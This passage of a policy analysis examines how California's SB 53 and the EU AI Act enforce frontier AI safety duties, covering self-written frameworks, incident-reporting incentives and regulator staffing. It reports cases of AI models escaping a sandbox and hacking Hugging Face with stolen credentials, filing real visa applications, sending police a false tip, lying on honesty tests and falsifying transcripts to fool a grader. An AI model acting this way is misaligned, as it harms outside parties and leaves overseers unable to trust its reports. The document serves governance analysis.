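These disputes arise because developers write their own rules, but there are good reasons to let them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma for legislators. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, society may remain exposed to serious risks. SB 53 tries to avoid this by letting companies, which have much of the relevant expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The report lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. Some of the report's contributors now have a stake in the outcome. One has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor works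 at California's Office of Emergency Services.

OpenAI's hacking tests support the case for flexibility. The company used to report scores on high school, college and professional challenges, but later kept only the professional ones because models had improved so much. It also replaced or expanded some of its cyber tests in July, August and November 2025 and in February 2026. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If the law had named the best tests available that month, developers might already be spending time on some that provide little useful information.

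Another drawback of a fixed test is that, if its questions were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. The models would then appear safer than they were. OpenAI has called for institutions that can update safety standards as evidence accumulates, and Dean Ball, the adviser who later joined the company, argued that the technology was changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

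The main objection to letting developers write their own safety rules is that they benefit from weak ones. ARI argues that developers' expertise should inform the rules but that they should not write them alone. Gallagher's account of xAI shows that precise promises do not remove the problem. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the company published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. It said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Under SB 53, a developer that did this could face a penalty, but it could avoid one next time by writing a looser threshold.

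Gallagher accepts that legislators should probably not write technical standards either. She points to financial accounting in the United States, where an expert non-profit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board, so companies cannot choose the rules that auditors check them against. If an AI developer wrote its own framework with few requirements, an auditor would probably find that it complied, but the public would learn little about whether its models were safe.

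A legislature could also let developers choose their tests but set strict rules for reporting them. It could require developers to report the exact model version they tested, the number of attempts, every test they started but did not publish, and the threshold they set beforehand. These requirements would not go out of date when a better hacking test appeared. They would also make hiding a result riskier, because a company that can now leave it out would have to make a false statement instead. The regulator would still have to examine the logs of at least a few evaluations to find out whether the reports were true.

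## Incident reporting when only the developer knows what happened

A regulator knows when to expect the results of a safety evaluation, because the developer has to publish them when it releases the model. But an incident report is due only if something goes wrong. If a developer sends California no reports for a year, officials cannot tell whether it had no incidents, missed one, decided that one did not count, or knew that one counted and did not report it.

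### From an event to a checked report

Before a regulator can act on an incident, someone at the developer has to notice it, staff have to decide whether the law covers it, and managers have to report it. An official then has to read and check the report.

A developer can take months to notice an incident. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. In another case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and applied for visas there. It submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them, according to UA.News'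 *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that Anthropic found these incidents in late September too. The May application therefore went unnoticed for about four months.

A reporting deadline does not shorten the time a developer takes to notice an incident. SB 53's 15-day period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that took four months to notice one would still be on time if it reported two weeks later.

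The developer also classifies the incident. If it decides that the law does not apply, it sends no report, and no official reviews the decision. New York employers can exempt themselves from the hiring software law in a similar way.

A developer that knows what happened may still delay reporting it. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before completing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. People whose systems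 have been breached cannot protect themselves during such delays, even if the company has good reasons to investigate first.

Incident reports can be very short, which makes them hard to verify. California's reporting form must ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An official can quickly see whether a developer has answered all four questions, but would need the developer's logs to find out whether the answers are true.

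### When reporting pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reports to Becker's model of offending. In their version, a violator can report the violation and pay a fixed sanction, r. If he stays silent, he faces Becker's expected penalty, pF (the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught). A risk-neutral violator reports if

r ≤ pF.

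Self-reports can save a regulator money without weakening deterrence. Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 factories, of which 300 have spilled a chemical. It inspects one factory in ten and fines violators $100,000, so a factory that spills faces an expected fine of $10,000. The agency now offers a $10,000 fine and no inspection to any factory that reports its own spill. The 300 factories lose nothing on average by reporting. If they all do, the agency inspects a tenth of the other 700, which takes 70 inspections instead of 100, and the average fine for a spill is still $10,000.

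The offer works only because the agency still inspects the factories that report nothing. If those inspections stopped, p would fall to zero and no factory would pay anything to report. Self-reporting therefore reduces the number of inspectors a regulator needs, but the regulator still needs some.

An AI developer does not owe a fine under SB 53 merely for having an incident, so r has to represent the other burdens of reporting, such as lawyers' fees, bad publicity, officials' questions and evidence that someone could use in a lawsuit. Kaplow and Shavell defined r more narrowly, but the arithmetic is the same. If the fine for staying silent is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 5%, reporting is worthwhile only if r is no more than $50,000. A large company could spend that much on legal advice before it sent a report.

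If the developer in the earlier example expected a report to delay a release by a week, at a cost of about $77 million, it would lose less by paying a $1 million fine than by reporting, even if it were certain to be caught. With that example's maximum EU fine of $1.2 billion and the same 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $60 million, so the developer would gain from reporting if doing so cost less than that.

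These calculations leave out reputation and conscience, which can also lead a company to report. Anthropic itself told the State Department about the visa applications, and OpenAI has published long accounts of its failures. Fines of $1 million probably had little influence on either decision.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons why some violators do not report. The discount for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the penalty or their chance of being caught, or not realise that they have done anything reportable. And some may know that their violation is especially hard to detect.

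Developers can judge how likely a particular incident is to be discovered. A company whose agents broke into a bank should expect the bank to notice, but if the agents escaped from one part of the company's own network to another, probably only its staff could find out. A 5% average chance of being caught might include a 60% chance for incidents of the first kind and almost none for the second. Developers that weigh the chance of being caught when deciding whether to report will mostly report the incidents that the regulator was most likely to hear about anyway.

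### What developers must report

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
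- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), reports that legislators narrowed some of the other categories shortly before the law passed to cover only events that result in harm. A model that escapes its developer's control and injures nobody therefore falls outside the third category, even if it nearly killed someone.

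The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the example with a 5% chance of being caught, the old maximum would have made it worth spending up to $500,000 on a report.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
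| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same events as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |

In California, developers send the 24-hour warning to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, and other reports to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois give developers much less time than California's usual 15 days, but no deadline applies to an event outside the states' definition of a reportable incident. According to Fischer and Presta, by the end of November 2026 none of the known cases in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments clearly met that definition.

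The EU's definition is broader. It includes serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, as well as death and injury. The European Commission has said it also includes cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding.

California exempts the reports from its public records law, although officials may pass them to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the reports and removes names. Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging for developers and keeps details of their security weaknesses from hackers. But it prevents people outside government from correcting a report. If a developer described a break-in at another company as brief and harmless, that company might have logs proving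 otherwise but would never see the report.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known test of these rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the open internet. The agents escaped through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly by using stolen credentials. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

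Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm, as victims do in complaint-led enforcement. But it is a technology company that knows a lot about AI, and it recognised the signs of an automated attack. A small charity might not have noticed the break-in.

OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California. At a state Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and there had been neither. There was also no sign of catastrophic harm.

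The category on deception is less clear-cut. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts (records of what the agents did) the researchers evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated reasoning was about fooling the program that marked the test, never about fooling people.

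It is debatable whether that program was part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring" and whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A cautious developer could have reported the attack and let the state decide. If a developer reads the law more narrowly and does not report, SB 53 does not require it to tell anyone that it considered the question.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to, because the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. The company may have wanted to be safe, since the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches and the possible fines are much larger. It may also have seen little point in keeping quiet about an attack that was already public.

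### An investigation on agreed terms

No law required an independent investigation of the attack, so OpenAI could decide whether to allow one and what it would cover. It let in two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

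The investigators looked at events between 26 June and 13 July, mostly those in the last week. They agreed not to examine earlier incidents during training, how OpenAI had investigated the attack or how it planned to prevent another. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

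They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They said that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

Within these limits, they found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had used a shared message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was marked so that they could cheat. Other developers can use these findings to look for similar behaviour in their own systems.

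But a regulator would also want to know when OpenAI's staff first saw signs of trouble, who decided to carry on, and whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The terms of the investigation excluded most of this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had earlier criticised OpenAI's reading of its safety framework, told Mission Local that the report did a good job but hardly discussed the company's organisational failures. A company may be more willing to show outsiders what its agents did than what its managers knew, because only evidence about the managers is likely to reveal fault at the company. California's Attorney General later pursued these questions with subpoenas and a lawsuit.

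### Incidents that developers do not notice

The European Commission has a legal right to reports of serious incidents, but it still does not know how many there have been. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that developers had been sending reports but the Commission had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced and which had happened in Europe.

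Virkkunen also said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. Larger fines for failing to report cannot solve this problem, because a company cannot report an incident it does not know about. Suppose that developers notice half of all reportable incidents, recognise 80% of those as reportable, and report 90% of the ones they recognise. The regulator would hear about 36 of every 100 reportable incidents. If larger fines persuaded developers to report every incident they recognised, the regulator would still hear about only 40.

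Better monitoring would help more. If developers noticed 90% of incidents and nothing else changed, the regulator would hear about 65. A legislature could require developers to monitor their agents and penalise those that do it badly. This duty is easier to enforce than a duty to report unknown events because, even when nothing has gone wrong, an inspector can check whether a company keeps logs and whether anyone reads them.

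Fining developers for failing to report incidents could even make monitoring worse. If a developer has to report whatever it discovers, it can avoid awkward reports by looking less closely. It needs some monitoring to know whether its products work, but it might put off searching old test logs. Anthropic, for example, could easily have avoided making its late discoveries by not searching.

### Why counts of reports mislead

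A rise in incident reports does not by itself show that AI has become more dangerous. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) explains that systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting failures better, or more people may be using the systems. To tell these apart, a regulator needs to measure exposure, or the number of chances for something to go wrong. Self-driving cars are a rare case where this is easy, because regulators can count crashes per million miles.

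Suppose that in one year Developer A reports 12 incidents over 40 million hours of agent work, and Developer B reports three over one million hours. B's rate is three incidents per million hours, ten times A's rate of 0.3, but the counts alone would make A appear four times as dangerous.

Hours may not be the right measure either. An agent that summarises documents for an hour has fewer chances to do damage than one that spends the hour testing hacking tools. Regulators would also have to agree on what counts as one incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack, and about 700 of them took part in it. Regulators could count that as one incident or 700, and the choice would greatly change a company's record.

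Better figures on exposure would still not show how many incidents a company had missed. If two developers each have 20 incidents, and one notices and reports 15 while the other notices and reports three, the more careful company will appear to have five times as many incidents. A regulator that publicly ranked developers by their reports would give the careful one a reason to stop looking for incidents.

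California's first annual summary will have both weaknesses. The law does not require it to include a measure of exposure, and it will cover only the few kinds of event in the state's definition. If it shows no incidents, readers could easily take this as a sign of safety, even though the attack on Hugging Face would not have appeared in it.

### Proposals to widen reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations. The first two would require developers to also report near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. With these changes, the attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable in California.

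A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, though it notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Reports of near misses are useful because near misses are more common than disasters. If one escape in 200 injured somebody, a regulator that heard about every escape could start asking questions after the first, while one that heard only about injuries would learn of the problem after about 200 escapes on average.

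The main difficulty is deciding what "could have" caused harm. Almost any mistake by an agent with internet access could have been serious in slightly different circumstances, and a small office could not read a report on each one. California's Office of Emergency Services made a related point when it told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

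That limit is reasonable, but a near-miss rule can stay within it. If a criminal steals an AI company's payroll records, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident that other laws already cover. When an agent leaves its sandbox and attacks another company, however, the danger comes from the AI system itself. A legislature could require developers to report the second kind of incident but not the first. The state's reply explains why the law has a threshold, but not why an attack by 700 agents should fall below it.

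GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The law could set the scope of these investigations, so that a company could not exclude questions about its own conduct. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers and rules on which data developers must preserve. Tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. Preserving data matters because the developer's records may be the only evidence of what happened. The records also have to be hard to alter, since the agents in the July attack falsified some of their own records.

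To make developers more candid, GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also proposed protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It suggested that developers could pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. Developers need protection because a candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

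Kaplow and Shavell's model shows the danger of making a safe harbour too generous. They set the sanction for reporting equal to the expected penalty for silence, so that violators are still penalised. If reporting carried no sanction, a developer could run careless tests, report each escape and never be penalised. The law could prevent this by barring the use of the report as evidence while leaving the developer liable for carelessness proved by other means. It could also withdraw the protection from a company that does not fix the problem it reported. This would fit GovAI's last recommendation, that developers should have to plan repairs and regulators should check that they make them.

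New York's RAISE Act may have the same problem. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the Act gives some actors reasons to avoid reporting, and they propose systems that make reports less burdensome to file. They also point out that developers may not see incidents involving open models, which anyone can download and run. The person running the model may then be the only one who knows what happened, and a reporting duty that applies only to the developer will not capture the incident.

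### The federal demand for disclosure

In September 2026, no general federal law required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA published. Other laws cover some incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of their personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to report it if no data leaked and investors and consumers lost nothing.

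The federal government's stated position changed in October. On 4 October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said AI companies had to report incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. According to RMF24, the task force called this a critical national security duty and said the government would not tolerate delays.

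UA.News reports that the statement did not specify how the government would check that companies obeyed or what would happen to those that did not. The task force's legal authority is also unclear. Trump's announcement gave no indication of its powers, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, and the accord that six technology companies had signed with him the week before was voluntary and seems to have no legal force. In the self-reporting model, this means that nobody outside the government knows F, which may be zero.

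Companies might still take the demand seriously. One of the task force's leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public about the safety of their products. The federal government also has many informal ways to put pressure on a company that ignores it. But when reporting relies on goodwill, a company cannot be sure which incidents it has to report or when, and an official who wants to punish a late report would have to find another law that the company had broken.

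Clayton described mandatory reporting as still undecided. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that on 17 October the task force was considering such requirements. The task force had until early February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to send the president its recommendations. Emil Michael, another of its leaders, was designing a process for developers to notify federal officials. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that in early November Michael promised that within two weeks the government would set out all the laws that apply to American AI developers.

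The most detailed federal document so far is a set of voluntary practices for handling incidents when developers train and evaluate advanced agents, published in October by three agencies that deal with technical standards and cybersecurity. Hoefer explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident can count even if it harms nobody outside the company, but not if its main cause is an outsider manipulating the agent. The agencies treat near misses separately and give developers a way to share information about both with the government. They also ask developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, investigate the causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

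This definition would probably cover both the attack on Hugging Face and the visa applications, so the voluntary federal standard is wider than California's mandatory one. California could give the federal standard some legal force, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal guidance as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules if the guidance is at least as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chose to follow the guidance would then violate California law by breaking it. But few developers are likely to choose a rule that makes them report more.

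## The offices that enforce frontier AI duties

The EU and California already impose duties on frontier AI developers. New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027, and New York is creating an office to enforce its rules. In the EU, a single office does everything from reading developers' reports to fining them. California splits the work between three departments that also handle earthquakes, fraud cases and the state's computer systems.

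| Office | Staff | Technical staff for AI | Budget | Role | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 in 2026, with 71 in the two enforcement units | Most of the 40 or so people in its safety unit | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 | Investigates developers, tests models, orders changes and imposes fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
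| California Office of Emergency Services | 1,914 posts for all its work | No figure given | $3 billion for all its work | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks | None of its own |
| California Attorney General | 6,093 posts for all the work of his department | No figure given | $1.3 billion for all its work | Receives employees' reports and sues developers | $1 million per violation |
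| California Department of Technology | One permanent post requested for SB 53 | The same post, for an IT manager | $360,000 once, besides the post | Advises on which developers the law should cover | None |

The California figures come from the governor's budget proposals for 2026–27.

### How many people work at the AI Office

Published staff figures for the AI Office vary because they count different people at different times. When the Commission was planning the office in early 2024, it expected to need about 100 staff, 20 of them from its own departments, according to Euronews (2024). It expected no additional money for them in the EU's 2021–2027 budget. By May 2026, the Commission's web page *European AI Office* put the number at more than 125. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that there were more than 140, according to Pisonero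 Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. More than 40 of them were in the safety unit, which deals with the most capable models.

Only about half of the office's staff work on enforcement. Four of its six units deal with other subjects, including robotics, innovation and health. The other two, for AI safety and for regulation and compliance, had 71 people between them when the office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

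The Commission hopes to add about 40 contract staff to these two units during 2027, but may cancel or delay the posts if the budget falls short, according to its advertisement, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026). In the same month, McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported that 38 additional people would start monitoring AI companies. These may be the same posts, although the application deadline for the 40 was not until September. Nair's *The Enforcement Desk* (2026) gives a total of about 165 staff, which seems to add the 40 planned posts to the old figure of 125. Adding them to 140 instead gives about 180, if nobody leaves.

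The total of 165 is also easy to confuse with a recommendation for 160. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. If the Commission fills all its planned posts and keeps its current staff, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027, some of whom will work on other parts of the AI Act.

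Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain reached its figure, but other proposals have been similar. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200 people. According to European Business Review, Virkkunen had promised that many people by the end of 2025 to the team that enforces the EU's law on online platforms.

### From a question to a fine

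Only the AI Office can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so it avoids the disputes between national authorities that delay data protection cases. It also does not have to wait for national governments, some of which have been slow to prepare for enforcing their parts of the Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

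If the office suspected that a developer had cut short its test for biological weapons risks, it would probably start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which it asks questions and assesses whether the company complies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the office prefers to begin this way. If the answers did not satisfy the office, it could formally request the test records. It can fine a developer that refuses to answer or gives incomplete or misleading information, even if the test was adequate.

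If the records did not settle the matter, the office could test the model itself or appoint experts from its 60-member scientific panel to do so. An alert from the panel can also justify an evaluation. The developer would have to give the evaluators access through its API (the interface that lets outside software use the model) or by other means, which can include source code.

If the evaluation revealed a breach or a serious risk, the office could order the developer to run the missing test or add safeguards. In the most extreme case, it could restrict sales of the model in the EU or require the company to withdraw or recall it. The developer could also offer to fix the problem, and the Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the case. This would save months of work, but someone at the office would still need to check later that the company had kept its promise.

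The office could also fine the company up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it amounts to 15% of turnover.

A large developer may have more to fear from losing the European market than from a fine. If a company with a turnover of $40 billion earned a fifth of it in the EU, a year's ban on its products there would cost it $8 billion in sales, compared with a maximum fine of $1.2 billion. But a ban would hurt European companies that had built their own products on its models. Developers know that the Commission might therefore hesitate to impose one except in an emergency.

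The office cannot yet use these powers on every model. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission also plans to watch some companies more closely than others. Christoph reports that, under its guidelines, developers that sign the Code of Practice will receive more trust, while those that don't can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta is the best-known non-signatory. This is a little like Harrington's relaxed and watched groups, except that an AI developer can stay out of the watched group by signing the Code. If the office checks signatories too little, it may miss those that ignore the Code.

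### California's three departments

Under SB 53, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services. Their employees can report to the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties. The Department of Technology will advise the Legislature each year on whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The law does not assign model testing to any of these three offices.

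The first two departments are very large but have a lot of other work. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows that about four-fifths of the emergency office's budget goes to grants and disaster funding. The office also hopes to finish replacing the state's emergency call system, one of its biggest projects, in 2030. The Attorney General's department has far more lawyers than the AI Office, but they also handle subjects from antitrust to prisons.

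The Department of Technology requested much less for SB 53. It asked for one permanent IT manager and a one-time $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026). The department warned that without these resources it could not finish its first report by the 1 January 2027 deadline. The committee's staff recommended approving the request. The agenda also mentions two AI posts for the Office of Emergency Services, but those are for writing a cybersecurity guide under a different law.

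Dividing the work can leave each department with only part of the evidence. Suppose a developer tells the Office of Emergency Services that it has thoroughly assessed a model it uses internally, and one of the developer's engineers tells the Attorney General that managers cancelled half the tests. Either report might seem unremarkable alone, but together they would be a good reason to investigate. The law requires the emergency office to share the developer's summary only with people who have a specific need to know, so an official would have to realise that the Attorney General's lawyers needed it. The new IT manager is supposed to be the Department of Technology's main contact with both offices. That might help, but one person cannot do much to connect organisations of this size.

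The Legislature also weakened enforcement before it passed the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers. It also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The audits would probably have helped more than the larger penalty, because they could have given the Attorney General technical evidence without requiring him to hire engineers. They would have worked only if the auditors were competent and did not depend too much on developers for business.

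The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has started to build his own expertise. In February 2026, he told Reuters about a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, which gives no figures for the programme's staff or budget. Bonta said the state was still monitoring how OpenAI keeps its products safe. But he also talked about chatbots that have sexual conversations with children or give instructions for suicide, and about sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot, Grok. Victims of these harms, or their families, can complain. A small programme could easily, and justifiably, spend all its time on such cases, leaving none to look for safety tests that a developer had skipped.

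### Staff per company

Compared with other regulators, the AI Office seems well staffed for the number of companies it oversees. The American animal welfare agency, APHIS, has about one inspector or supervisor for every 150 businesses and institutions. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office has 71 enforcement staff, or between two and three per signatory. If they worked only on the six largest developers, each developer would have about 12, and the 40 planned posts would raise this to 18, similar to the Federal Reserve's ratio for the largest American banks.

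These ratios make staffing look better than it is, because not all of the 71 examine frontier developers. The compliance unit also handles banned uses of AI and the labelling of artificial images. Recent amendments to the Act gave the office responsibility for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for those inside very large online platforms and search engines. The 40 new recruits will include lawyers, paralegals and people who organise meetings and track deadlines. Investigations need these staff, but they cannot judge whether an engineer tried hard enough to make a model give a dangerous answer.

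The technical staff are not interchangeable either. The Commission's advertisement lists ten technical specialities, including the security of model weights, AI hardware, and risks such as weapons and loss of control. If half of the 40 posts went to technical specialists, spread evenly, each speciality would gain two people. One resignation could then leave a speciality with one new expert and nobody to check that person's work.

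Timing is another problem. Suppose six developers each release three models a year, and a proper check of one model takes four specialists six weeks. That is 432 weeks of work a year, which ten people could do if each worked about 43 weeks. The safety unit is several times that size. But if three developers released models in the same week, the office would need 12 specialists at once. Customers would also use each model for six weeks before its check was finished. Hiring more people would help the office handle simultaneous releases, but it could finish checks before customers start using the models only by beginning before release, which requires access to unfinished models.

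Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants have this kind of continuous access because they work on site. Posting two inspectors at each of six AI developers would take only 12 people, about a sixth of the AI Office's enforcement staff.

The AI Office's powers do not give it a permanent presence inside a developer. It can request records and access to models, but it needs to know enough to ask for the right ones. McNeil reports that it can interview a company's staff during an investigation, but a resident inspector could talk to them before there was reason to open one.

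Resident inspectors might have a harder job at an AI developer than at a power plant. A plant's pumps and pipes stay in one place, where an inspector can look at them, but AI tests run on computers that may be hundreds of miles from the people who design the tests. An inspector would therefore need an account on the developer's systems more than a desk in its building, and the skill to interpret what she found. Because most frontier developers are American, the EU would probably also need their consent to station officials at their headquarters, and the US government might object. President Trump has already complained about the EU's fines on American technology companies.

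### Pay and hiring rules

The AI Office pays well for a public body, but far less than leading AI companies. In December 2024, it offered legal and policy officers about €4,100 to €8,600 a month with limited taxes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). Transformer found that the office's advertised salaries in 2025 ranged from $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. An engineer who left such a job for the AI Office might have to give up at least seven-eighths of her pay.

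The EU could afford to close this gap for a small team. Paying 20 specialists $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, the amount the hypothetical developer in the earlier example saved by skipping one test. But the EU's pay scales are rigid, and its other officials might resent colleagues who earned ten times as much. California's $360,000 would pay one specialist earning $1 million a year for about four months.

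Some people accept lower pay because they care about the work. The AI Office's safety unit has recruited Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford University and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. Many other willing candidates are ineligible because contract staff must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe had a very small pool of AI talent, and that these people often moved to the United States or preferred other European cities to Brussels.

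There is also some pressure to balance nationalities among staff. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), an advertisement for a legal officer at the AI Office, especially encourages applicants from 14 underrepresented countries, but it reserves no posts for them, and the Commission promises to choose on merit.

Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in the autumn of 2025. By August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. New contract staff at this level have a nine-month probation. A specialist who started in July 2027 would finish probation in April 2028. By then, a developer that releases three models a year would have released at least two more.

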